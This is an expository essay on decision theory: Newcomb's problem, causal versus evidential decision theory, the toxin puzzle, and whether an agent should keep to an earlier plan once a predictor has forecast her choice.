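# Decision theory with predictors that anticipate the agent's later changes of mind

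## Background: choosing after someone has predicted the choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. In most standard problems, nobody reacts to her choice before she makes it. For example, whether it rains does not depend on whether she takes an umbrella. A smaller group of problems adds a predictor that forecasts her choice and acts on the forecast before she chooses. The predictor may have measured her brain, or may know people like her very well.

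These problems become harder if the agent can change her mind after the forecast. She may think again, meet a temptation she had planned to resist, or receive a threat, and a good predictor may have foreseen the change. Should she then keep to her earlier plan? The question draws on work about predictors, which starts from the two-box puzzle known as Newcomb's problem, and on work about choice over time, where the standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast.

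### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. The million was put in the opaque box if the predictor expected her to one-box, and the box was left empty if it expected her to two-box. The agent knows all of this, and nobody will touch the boxes again before she chooses.

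| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, thought up the puzzle. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party, through a mutual friend from Princeton, and published an article on it in 1969. Both boxes in Nozick's version were opaque. Later writers usually make the $1,000 visible, which makes the problem easier to explain without changing its structure.

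Nozick added a rule about agents who try to be unpredictable. If the predictor foresees that the agent will let a random event decide, such as a coin toss, the opaque box stays empty. An agent who tosses a fair coin then has an equal chance of getting $0 or $1,000, which is worse than taking both boxes. The rule applies only to agents who leave the decision to chance. If someone changes her mind at the last second for reasons of her own, the predictor still has to forecast her choice. Leslie (1991) imagined a predictor who could cope even with near-randomness. His narrator has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, always deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could, and each time a note in the opaque box has shown that the predictor knew what he would choose.

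### What each choice is worth

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both value an act by a weighted average of its possible outcomes. They differ over the weights. EDT is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Its weights are ordinary conditional probabilities:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

Here A is an act, S ranges over the possible states of the world (the opaque box is full or empty), u is the utility of doing A in state S, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A.

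CDT is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. There are several formulations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares. The philosopher David Lewis's is the easiest to set beside the formula for EDT:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A & K)

Each K is a full hypothesis about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. The two that matter in Newcomb's problem are that the million is there whatever she does and that it is absent whatever she does. The weight P(K) is the same for every act because her act does not influence which K is true.

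Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever way the agent chooses, and that utility is simply money. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, worked the evidential sum at this accuracy:

V(one-box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-box) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

For the causal sum, let q be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box:

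U(one-box) = q × $1,000,000

U(two-box) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under CDT, two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000 for every value of q, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison. Under EDT, one-boxing is ahead whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

"Right 90% of the time" is ambiguous, a point Schmidtz and Wright credit to the philosopher Isaac Levi. The calculation above requires the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing, given that the agent one-boxes. A track record might instead give the probability that an agent one-boxes, given that the predictor expected it, and the two probabilities can differ. Suppose the predictor expects ten of a hundred agents to one-box, and nine do; it expects the other ninety to two-box, and eighty-one do. Each kind of forecast is right 90% of the time. Yet eighteen agents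 one-box, and only nine of them find the million, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 rather than $900,000, though still far more than two-boxing.

Functional decision theory, the third answer, also favours one-boxing. On this view, one should choose as if determining the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted.

### Dominance, and "why ain'cha rich?"

The case for two-boxing does not need the causal formula. If the million is already in the opaque box, the agent gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only the opaque one. If it is not, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking only the opaque one. Two-boxing dominates because it leaves her $1,000 better off in either case. Nozick restated the argument in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column that Gardner devoted to Nozick's comments on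 readers' letters. He supposed that the opaque box has a transparent back and that somebody has been staring into it for a week. It seemed to him that this does not change the decision, and it makes it hard to think of the contents as still open.

The usual reply is that dominance reasoning would also justify bad choices. A student might argue that he should not study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. The argument fails because studying makes passing more probable. Perhaps, then, dominance reasoning holds only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem they are not, because a full box is much more probable given one-boxing.

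Nozick had considered this restriction in his original paper and rejected it because of the following case. A man knows that his father was either S, who died young of an inherited disease, or T, who did not carry it. The gene for the disease also inclines people towards scholarship. The man somewhat prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but he takes up baseball because choosing the academic life would be evidence that S was his father. Nozick called this "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since no choice of career can change who the man's father was. His choice is not independent of who his father was, but only because it is evidence about him, whereas in the student's case the act influences the result. If dominance reasoning fails only when the act influences the result, it still supports two-boxing.

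One-boxers must therefore explain why it is foolish to play baseball because of what that choice indicates about one's genes, but sensible to give up $1,000 because of what that choice indicates about the prediction. Nozick limited the parallel. He wrote that a clear case does not settle an unclear one unless the person who offers it can also explain why the unclear one is less clear, without appealing to anything that might justify a different decision. Schmidtz and Wright think the right choice depends on what the agent knows. If she is sure that her choice has no influence on the box's contents, she should take both boxes. If she knows only the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers, and cannot rule out some influence, she has reason to take one.

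The main argument for one-boxing is based on those averages. One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", because one-boxers mostly leave with a million and two-boxers mostly with a thousand, and both groups can see this in advance.

David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, answered for the two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". By the time a two-boxer chose, the opaque box was empty, and she took the $1,000 that was the most she could get. Wells makes the point more generally in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishing doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. On this reading, the one-boxers ended up richer because they had better opportunities, even though they made worse use of them.

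Lewis called the dispute a standoff and did not think that his answer should convert anybody. He asked whether a predictor could also reward what one-boxers consider irrational, by promising the million to whoever makes the choice that EDT condemns. It could not, because once the agent believes the promise, making that choice is excellent news about her finances, and EDT recommends it. Two-boxers can say that some situations reward irrationality and that nobody should count this against a theory. One-boxers never face such a situation by their own standards, unless it takes them by surprise, so they need not agree.

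Both sides have since offered new arguments. *Two-boxing is irrational* defends one-boxing. It argues that an agent who has settled on taking both boxes can cite only one aim in her defence, to get more than she would by one-boxing, and denies that this aim justifies her. Against EDT, Wells constructed a new problem in which, he claims, followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT although both have the same opportunities. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* replies that Wells's example could describe four different decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each.

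Philosophers disagree about how many boxes to take. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed the profession in 2020 and reported the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). PhilPapers' *Survey Results* lists 39.03% for two boxes, 31.19% for one box and 30.81% for some other answer, among 1,071 respondents. The total exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Specialists favoured two boxes much more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown by field, has 73% of decision theorists for two boxes and 21% for one, though there were only 48 of them. Readers who wrote to *Scientific American* in the 1970s favoured one box. Of the first 148 who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both, while the rest proposed to cheat or denied that the situation was possible.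 These readers were not a random sample, so the contrast suggests at most that training in the subject makes a difference.

### Choosing over time

In several of those letters, readers said that their answer would depend on when the predictor made the forecast. If it came before they had even heard of the problem, they would take both boxes, since none of their thinking could have affected it. If it came after they had begun to think, they would try to decide on one box so that the predictor would detect the decision. Some added that they hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick commented in Gardner's column that they gave the predictor too little credit. The sums above support him if the 90% accuracy extends to people who switch at the end, because their plan is then a form of two-boxing and is worth the same $101,000 on EDT.

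Causal decision theorists can accept a more defensible version of this thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to reconcile the two camps, in which a rational person who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box. The disposition leads the predictor to forecast one-boxing and later leads the person to one-box. CDT can recommend cultivating it, because doing so causes the million to be in the box, and still hold that the later act of one-boxing, considered by itself, is irrational. CDT can therefore advise the agent to prepare to one-box before the forecast but to two-box after it, so we need terms for what the agent might be choosing at each time.

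An act is what the agent does at a given moment, such as picking up one box. A plan is a course of later acts that she chooses in advance. A policy is a broader rule for what she does in each situation she might meet, including ones that never arise, such as being threatened. A commitment is anything done earlier that ensures a later act. It may be an outside device, like a rope or a contract with penalties, or a resolution, provided that she keeps it.

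Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens sing but expected the song to lure him into danger, so he told his companions to tie him to the mast and not to release him when he struggled. Suppose that before the voyage he would most like to hear the song and sail on, would next prefer to take another route and hear nothing, and would least like to hear the song and steer for the rocks. Suppose also that while the song lasts he will prefer to steer for the rocks. We could imagine that the song destroys his reason, but the case is more awkward for decision theory if he reasons perfectly well and wants something different. Steering for the rocks would then satisfy his strongest preference at the time.

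A naive chooser makes the plan that looks best now without considering whether he will follow it. In the story of the Sirens, he sails toward them without having himself tied to the mast, intending to listen and pass by. When the song begins, he chooses again based on the preferences he has then, and his ship is wrecked.

A sophisticated chooser forecasts his own later choices and plans around them. He treats "listen unbound and sail on" as unavailable because he foresees that he would not do it. If there is a rope, he uses it and gets his best outcome. Without one, he takes the other route, where he is safe but does not hear the song. Similarly, someone who at every point prefers watching one episode of a series to watching none still leaves the television off, because she foresees that she would go on to watch a second.

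A resolute chooser carries out his earlier plan because he adopted it. A resolute Ulysses sails within earshot untied and holds his course. He gets the best outcome by his original ranking without needing to be tied up, if such a person is possible and if holding course is rational for him. Several philosophers think it can be rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, Michael Bratman argues that planning agents are under a general rational pressure to keep to a plan that has nothing wrong with it, and that they should care how they will view the plan once it is finished. Ulysses, having sailed past, would be glad that he held on. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further and hold that rationality consists in following the deliberative procedure that best serves one's concerns, even when it requires an act that doesn't serve them on its own. One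 objection is that this gives an agent who sees no remaining benefit in the act no reason to perform it. Many also find the theory's results unbelievable in cases like the toxin puzzle, which offers a prize for merely intending to drink something unpleasant.

The sophisticated chooser and the predictor both forecast a later choice and act on the forecast. A sophisticated Ulysses forecasts his own choice. In Newcomb's problem, someone else forecasts the agent's choice and then hands out the money, and the agent cannot make that forecast more favourable by hoping.

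### The order of events

Both kinds of problem fit a single timeline:

1. The agent plans. She may also adopt a policy or make a commitment, or she may do nothing at all.
2. The predictor forecasts what she will do, and acts on the forecast.
3. Something new may happen: a second thought, a temptation, a threat.
4. The agent acts.

In the standard Newcomb's problem, the predictor decides whether to fill the box at step 2, and nothing happens at step 3. The letter-writers who hoped to switch wanted to change their minds at step 3. Agents who cultivate a disposition do so at step 1, when it can still influence the prediction. CDT's case for two-boxing applies at step 4, because nothing the agent does then can affect the prediction. Ulysses hears the song at step 3 and has to be tied up by the end of step 1.

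Step 3 comes after the forecast, but the predictor may already have allowed for it. A predictor who knows that the agent wavers under pressure, and that pressure is coming, will expect her to waver. The agent may know less about this than the predictor does. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026), which takes the Sirens as its motivating example, deals with agents who cannot map the whole tree of their future decisions and must roughly estimate the value of the points where the map stops. Such an agent can reach step 3 and face a choice that she has no plan for but that the predictor anticipated at step 2.

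## What the predictor forecasts: an intention, an act or a policy

Suppose an agent resolves on Monday to take only the opaque box. On Tuesday the predictor examines her, concludes that she is a one-boxer and puts $1,000,000 in the box. On Wednesday she changes her mind and takes both boxes. She would leave with $1,001,000, the most anyone can get. Whether this can happen depends on whether the predictor forecasts her intention, her act or her policy.

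An intention reader detects what the agent intends when it examines her. An act forecaster predicts what she will finally do, whatever she intends in the meantime. A policy forecaster predicts what she would do in each situation she might meet, including those that never arise.

| | What the predictor must get right | What a sincere one-boxer gets if she later takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Intention reader | What she intends when examined | $1,001,000 |
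| Act forecaster | What she finally does | $1,000, unless the forecast is wrong |
| Policy forecaster | What she would do in each possible situation | $1,000, unless the forecast is wrong |

In the standard problem, forecasting the act and forecasting the policy are equivalent, because the agent can meet only one situation. They differ when the forecast affects what she sees. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and that the predictor puts the million in only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million finds it missing, so she never reaches the situation that the forecast was about. An online forum post, *How to formalize predictors*, models this case by letting the predictor sample the player's decision when she sees both boxes full. Forecasts of how someone would respond to a threat have the same form.

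### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) described a predictor that reads only the agent's intention, and argued that it is surprisingly hard to exploit, even though this kind of predictor looks the easiest to exploit. A billionaire shows the agent a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will detect whether she has the intention. She does not have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will arrive hours before the time for drinking, and she is free to change her mind once she has it.

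If she plans to form the intention tonight and drop it after midnight, she does not intend to drink the toxin. At most, Kavka wrote, she intends to intend to drink it.

She next considers giving herself a reason to drink. She could make a promise to somebody who would never release her from it, sign a contract that gives her fortune to her least favourite political party if she does not drink, or hire a hitman to kill her if she does not. The billionaire's terms rule out such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

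She then remembers Newcomb's problem and looks for evidence that earlier recipients of the offer won only when they drank. She finds that she is the first to receive it or, in Kavka's alternative version, that past winners drank less often than past losers. This distinguishes the toxin puzzle from Newcomb's problem, where EDT favours one-boxing because it is evidence that the unseen box contains the money. In the toxin puzzle, she will know by ten in the morning whether the money has arrived, so drinking in the afternoon cannot give her new evidence about it. EDT and CDT therefore agree that she should not drink the toxin when the time comes.

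Wapner (2024) replaces the scanner with an imperfect lie detector and reports estimates that current methods correctly classify 70 to 80% of both true and false statements. At 80% accuracy, an agent who falsely claims that she intends to drink the toxin has a one-in-five chance of the million, worth $200,000 on average. A sincere claim is worth $800,000 on average, less the day's illness if she drinks. She can now expect some money from lying, but she still has a large incentive to form the real intention if she can.

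### Why the intention is hard to form

Kavka argued that an intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for acting, meaning features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. If an intention were instead a command to oneself, the agent could simply give it at midnight. The million gives the agent an overwhelming reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, because drinking does nothing to bring it about. Kavka concluded that people cannot intend whatever they want to, just as they cannot believe whatever they want to.

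Mele (1992) challenged this in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* with a character called Ted. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any non-fatal toxin that comes near him. Ted knows he gains nothing by drinking, but he will drink anyway, so he may as well intend to and collect the money. Mele also supposes that Ted never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it, which he would do only for a reason. He has no reason to abandon this one, because doing so would not spare him the illness. It seems, then, that Ted can intend to drink without having any reason to drink. Unlike the rest of us, he is confident that he will drink.

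Mele's explanation is that nobody can intend to do something while convinced that she will not even try to do it. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, agrees that Ted is a counterexample to Kavka but tries to explain the conviction itself. On his account, an ordinary agent cannot intend to drink because she expects to have no motive that could explain her drinking. A motive here is whatever moves someone to act, whether or not it justifies the act, and Rudy-Hiller argues that Ted's odd circumstances give him one.

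Rudy-Hiller also points out that people sometimes form intentions for the sake of having them. Someone may decide now which of two things she will do later, simply so she can stop thinking about it and get on with urgent work. The difficulty therefore cannot just be that the billionaire rewards the intention rather than the act.

These accounts differ on the nature of intention, but they give the same explanation of why an ordinary agent cannot intend to drink the toxin. She foresees that she will have nothing to gain from drinking it tomorrow afternoon, so she expects not to drink it, and this stops her from forming the intention. The billionaire does not need to forecast whether she will drink, because her own forecast already prevents the intention.

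An intention reader therefore penalises only the changes of mind that the agent herself expects. A naive chooser, who does not ask whether she will carry out her plans, could go to bed sincerely meaning to drink, pass the scan, and see no point in drinking the next day. She would have both the million and her health. A sophisticated chooser, who foresees this change of mind, would get nothing. Kavka allowed for such a result, writing that when reasons for intending and reasons for acting diverge, something has to give way, possibly the agent's own rationality, such as her correct belief that she need not drink.

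*Examining boxing and toxin* (Goldstein, 2003) describes a player of Newcomb's game who is in torment because she wants to be a one-boxer by temperament and then to undergo an unplanned change of temperament when it is time to choose. The change has to be unplanned for the same reason that the toxin drinker cannot plan to drop her intention. She may hope for the change, but the more confidently she expects it, the less she can be said to intend to take one box.

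### Whether she should follow through

The explanations so far assume that a rational agent would leave the toxin alone. David Gauthier rejected that assumption. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) sets out the underlying argument through a story about two farmers, adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and each would do better if they harvested together. The neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return, and he is a good judge of sincerity. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he would lose nothing by breaking his word. If he thinks that a rational person always does what will benefit him most from that point on, he knows that he will not return the help. He therefore cannot sincerely promise to do so, and he harvests alone.

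Gauthier concluded that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. The farmer can give a sincere assurance and can break one, but he cannot choose to do both together, because choosing to give one involves intending to keep it. His best available choice is to give the assurance and keep it. Gauthier therefore assessed ways of deliberating by their whole effect on how well a person's life goes, including the acts they make possible, such as giving the assurance.

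He did not want to hold people to every foolish promise, so he proposed testing whether keeping the assurance would leave the agent better off than if she had never given one. Someone who promises to meet an acquaintance, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, need not go. Someone who offers $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50 must still pay if the object is worth $100 to her. She could have offered less, but she is still better off than if she had made no offer.

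Drinking the toxin easily passes this test, since the agent who drinks has a million dollars and a day's illness, and without the intention she would have had neither. According to Rudy-Hiller, Gauthier held in later work that an agent who forms the intention has a reason to drink because drinking is part of the best course open to her. Forming the intention and then not drinking would be better, but Gauthier did not count it as a course she can choose.

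This still allows some changes of mind. Gauthier noted that someone may sincerely give an assurance and later drop it for good reason, for example because circumstances differ from those she expected or her values have changed. He excluded only sincerely resolving to do something while planning to break that resolution.

Michael Bratman also thinks that plans should have some stability, though less than Gauthier required. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he describes stability as a rational resistance to reconsidering. People with limited time, who need to coordinate with others, cannot reopen every question, and they often rely on habits about when to do so. Such a habit could keep an agent to her plan despite many small temptations. It is hard to see how it could get her to drink the toxin, because the prospect of a day's pain for nothing gives her an obvious reason to reconsider.

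For cases where the agent does think again, Bratman adds a condition about whether she would later regret having stuck to her plan. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, explains that Bratman was dissatisfied with both of the usual theories. Under resolution, people can't act on a new ranking of their options even when they should, and sophistication can't explain why they should sometimes keep to a plan despite their current ranking. The regret condition distinguishes the plans they should keep from those they should drop. Ulysses would not regret having held his course, while the agent who drank the toxin would wish she had poured it away, since the money was already hers. Rudy-Hiller reports that Bratman also holds that one may form an intention for the sake of its benefits only if one expects that carrying it out will be rational. If drinking would not be rational, the agent cannot rationally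 form the intention to drink, which is close to Kavka's conclusion.

Gauthier accepted a similar link between intending and acting, but he disagreed with Bratman about what the agent should compare when the afternoon comes. Gauthier compared drinking with never having formed the intention, and on that comparison drinking leaves her far better off. Bratman compared sticking to the plan with abandoning it, and sticking to it leaves her worse off by a day's illness. Bratman's comparison seems closer to the choice she faces, because by then she can no longer choose not to have formed the intention. Gauthier could answer that people who deliberate Bratman's way never get the million.

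Hinchman (2017) argues that forming an intention makes it rational for a person to follow through, even if she would abandon the intention if she reconsidered. If he is right, someone who intends to take one box could rationally do so simply because she never reconsiders. An act forecaster would then have to judge both whether she will reconsider and what she would conclude if she did.

### Burgess's two stages

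Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, points out that in both Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle, someone can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it. He also divides Newcomb's problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has gained the information it will base the forecast on. Burgess advises the agent to commit herself to one-boxing during the first stage, while she can still influence whether the million goes into the box. He argues that during the second stage, her evidence clearly supports taking both boxes.

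The second stage begins when the predictor scans the agent's brain, rather than when it fills the box. If it scans the brain on Tuesday and fills the box on Thursday, Wednesday is already part of the second stage.

Burgess does not advise the agent to plan a switch. Someone who plans to take both boxes has not committed herself to taking one, just as someone who plans to pour the toxin away does not intend to drink it. Making the commitment is difficult for an agent who knows the whole analysis in advance. If she accepts during the first stage that two-boxing will be rational in the second, and she expects to act rationally, she expects to two-box. She therefore needs a commitment to one-boxing that will hold even though she already accepts the argument for two-boxing.

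The predictor may be able to anticipate second-stage thinking even though it stops gathering information before that stage begins. A brain scan might reveal that the agent respects dominance arguments and tends to think again at the last minute. If these traits will make her switch, the predictor already has the relevant information.

The assumption is more plausible when the change of mind depends on something new. For example, a stranger might send the agent a persuasive letter in favour of two-boxing after the scan. A commenter on *How to formalize predictors*, discussing coin tosses, distinguishes a mind reader, who can predict only what goes on in the agent's mind, from a predictor like Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that calculates the future from the present state of the physical world. A mind reader might know how the agent would respond to such a letter without knowing that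 one was coming, while a sufficiently powerful demon would know both.

### A forecast of the final act

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, which set out a forerunner of functional decision theory, Yudkowsky (2010) stipulated that the predictor forecasts the act the agent finally performs. Any resolutions she makes, or pretends to make, along the way are irrelevant. He recalled a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a petrol station, and who considered this acceptable as long as he intended to buy petrol when he turned in and changed his mind only afterwards. Yudkowsky assumed that such manoeuvres would not fool the predictor.

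He described Newcomb's problem as a process that uses the same fact about the agent twice. At 7 a.m. the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, depending on the sort of choice she will make, and at 8 a.m. she makes it. If she resolves at 6 a.m. to take one box but takes both at 8, she was already someone who would take both at 7. The toxin offer does not fit this description. The billionaire pays for the agent's state of mind at midnight, so someone who sincerely intends to drink the toxin but later changes her mind receives the same payment as someone who drinks it.

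Yudkowsky's stipulation shows what a successful late switch would require, though it does not show that anyone could build such a predictor. To profit from switching against an intention reader, the agent must be sincere on Tuesday and change her mind on Wednesday. If the predictor forecasts her act instead, her sincerity on Tuesday is at most evidence about what she will do on Wednesday, and she can profit from switching only if the predictor has made a mistake.

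### What a late switch is worth

How likely would the mistake have to be? Let q now stand for the chance that the predictor foresaw the switch. If so, the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. If not, it is full and she gets $1,001,000. Before the forecast, a plan to switch is therefore worth:

Switch = q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000

If the predictor always recognises people who will keep to one box, they get $1,000,000. Switching to both boxes is better only if q, the probability that the predictor foresees the switch, is below 0.001.

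| Chance that the predictor foresaw the switch | Value of planning to switch | Compared with staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,001,000 | +$1,000 |
| 0.001 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 0.01 | $991,000 | −$9,000 |
| 0.1 | $901,000 | −$99,000 |
| 0.5 | $501,000 | −$499,000 |
| 0.9 | $101,000 | −$899,000 |

Real predictors might also mistake some stayers for switchers. If they do so with probability r, staying is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − r), and switching is better when q is below r + 0.001. Whether switching is better therefore depends on how well the predictor can tell switchers from stayers. If the predictor cannot distinguish them at all, q equals r and switching gains the full $1,000. If the predictor is right about 90% of each group, q = 0.9 and r = 0.1, so switching is worth $101,000 and staying is worth $900,000, the same figures as in the evidential calculation for Newcomb's problem.

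CDT accepts this comparison before the forecast, because the plan the agent adopts can influence what the predictor finds. Once she is standing in front of the boxes, q is her probability that the box is already empty, and it no longer affects CDT's advice. As in the causal sum for Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better by $1,000, even if she is almost certain that the predictor foresaw her change of mind. EDT does not use the same q for both acts, because keeping to one box would be evidence that she was never going to switch. Whether CDT's change of advice is a dynamic inconsistency is a further question.

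The agent may not know whether she will switch. Suppose that she has a probability p of giving in when she sees the boxes. *How to formalize predictors* considers a player who tosses a coin and asks what the predictor would then learn. It might be the odds, a random sample drawn with the same odds, or the actual result. If the predictor gets a sample, the box is full with probability 1 − p, and the agent picks up the extra $1,000 with probability p:

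Value = (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + p × $1,000 = $1,000,000 − p × $999,000

A 10% chance of giving in then costs her $99,900 on average. The average is the same if the predictor foresees the actual result, but she never gets $1,001,000.

If the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities, the agent may have no best option. Suppose the predictor fills the box unless the agent is certain to take both boxes. The agent can then raise any chance of switching below 1 slightly and get a slightly higher expected payoff, but at 1 the box is empty. The post gives this as one reason to prefer the model in which the predictor gets a sample.

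### Whether a foreseen change of mind is a free one

Some recent essays on internet forums argue that a predictor who foresees every change of mind leaves the agent no free choice. Asking which boxes she should take would then be like asking what an already wired circuit should output. In one version, she made her real decision the last time she thought about such problems before the predictor examined her, and she merely carries it out at the boxes. In another, either she is free when she reaches the boxes, so she can surprise the predictor and should take both, or she is not free and has nothing to decide.

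The usual reply is that foreseeing a choice is different from making it. Anyone who knows that six times seven is forty-two can foresee what a calculator will display, but the calculator's own computation produces the answer. Likewise, the agent's deliberation produces her act, and the predictor is right because it correctly anticipates that deliberation. She still has to deliberate, because she does not know in advance what she will decide.

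This reply seems correct, though it does not settle how many boxes to take. A causal decision theorist can agree that the agent really deliberates and still advise her to take both. The dilemma is less convincing, because it assumes that a choice is free only if the predictor could fail to foresee it. We often predict what our friends will do from their reasons, and we do not think this makes them less free. A defender of the argument can answer that our friends are not trying to prove us wrong, and that someone has lost her freedom only if she would remain predictable even when she tried not to be. But the agent in Newcomb's problem usually wants money, not unpredictability, and a predictor can be very accurate just by knowing how she goes about getting it.

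The problems also don't require a perfect predictor. EDT favours one-boxing even at an accuracy of 51%, and a predictor that weak will often be wrong about people who change their minds. In the toxin puzzle, only the agent makes a forecast, and she still cannot plan to change her mind after midnight.

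## When a change of mind is dynamic inconsistency

Before the forecast, an agent who follows CDT prefers to take one box when the time comes, but after the forecast she prefers to take two. Critics call this dynamic inconsistency because her preference changes even though her basic desires and the relevant information stay the same. A change of mind alone doesn't establish dynamic inconsistency, because people can have good reasons for deciding differently later.

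### Three reasons for deciding differently

The agent may come to want something else, as when Ulysses ranks his options one way on shore and another while the Sirens sing. Yudkowsky traces the idea of dynamic consistency to the economist Robert Strotz, who wrote in 1955 about people whose ranking of the same options shifts as time passes. Economists often call any foreseeable shift of this kind dynamic inconsistency. On the narrower definition used here, Ulysses is not inconsistent if his basic desires really change, because he is then more like two people who want different things.

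An agent may also change her mind because she learns something or faces new incentives. The change is still dynamically inconsistent if her plan already allowed for the new information or incentives. Suppose a shopkeeper plans to open on Sunday but stays shut because someone threatens to break her windows. Opening is now worse for her than she expected, so her change of mind is not inconsistent. It would be inconsistent if she had already considered this threat and preferred to open despite it, but no longer did.

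Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox shows how someone can reverse her preference after news she had already allowed for. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, yet prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose such a person plays a game in which a hundred-sided die is rolled at noon. If it shows more than 34, she gets nothing. Otherwise, the position of a switch at 12:05 decides her prize. Y pays $2,400, and X gives her a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. The switch starts at Y. Before noon she pays a penny to move it to X, because she is comparing a 33% chance with a 34% chance. If the die shows 34 or less, she pays another penny to move it back, because she can now have $2,400 for certain. Her desires have not changed. She has learned the result of the roll, but the switch mattered only if the die showed 34 or less, so she had already chosen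 X for that case when she paid the first penny. Her reversal is therefore dynamic inconsistency in the strict sense, and it costs her two cents.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent wants money throughout and learns nothing about what the opaque box contains. The only change between her planning and her acting is that the forecast has been made. Decision theorists disagree about whether this change can justify a new decision.

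### The charge against causal decision theory

The argument that CDT is dynamically inconsistent has four premises:

1. Before the forecast, a CDT agent who expects Newcomb's problem would pay for a device that forces her to take one box.
2. If she reaches the boxes without such a device, she takes both.
3. Her basic desires and her relevant information are the same at both times.
4. Taking one box brings the same outcome whenever she decides to do it.

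If all four are true, she prefers in advance an act that she later rejects, and nothing in her desires, her information or the outcome explains why.

Causal decision theorists accept the first two premises. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the device raises an agent's expected winnings from $101,000 to $900,000, so she should pay up to $799,000 for it. Yudkowsky calls the fourth premise time-invariance. The argument fails without it, because an agent who does better by deciding early has an ordinary reason to pay to decide early. He supports the premise by pointing out that the predictor foresees late decisions as reliably as early ones. Someone who decides in front of the boxes to take only one will usually find the million there, just like someone who committed a week before.

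Causalists reply that the early decision and the late one have different effects. Yudkowsky explains the reply with a two-player game from McClennen, in which Row moves first and Column second:

| | Column plays not-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays not-D | Row 4, Column 3 | Row 1, Column 4 |
| Row plays D | Row 3, Column 1 | Row 2, Column 2 |

Whatever Row does, Column gets one point more by playing U. Row knows this, so he expects U and plays D to get 2 rather than 1. Each player ends up with 2, although not-D and not-U would have given Row 4 and Column 3. McClennen held that Column's own way of choosing causes this worse outcome, because Row would play not-D if he could count on not-U. Column should therefore be willing to give up some points for a device that rules out U. Even if he gives up 0.2, he ends up with 2.8 instead of 2.

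Column's preferences never reverse: he would rather have 4 than 3 both when he buys the device and when his turn comes. He buys the device to influence Row, so Row has to know about it. If Column resolves in private to play not-U, Row will play D, and Column will get 1, his worst result. Ulysses, by contrast, can solve his problem by making a resolution that holds, without having to convince anybody else.

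A CDT agent facing the predictor is in Column's position. She prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing, both before the forecast and after it. She pays for the device because it causes the predictor to fill the box. She would prefer a cheaper device that convinced the predictor she would take one box but left her free to take both. Ulysses, by contrast, needs a rope that actually holds him. The charge of dynamic inconsistency requires that the CDT agent once wanted the later act for its own sake, and this difference suggests that she never did.

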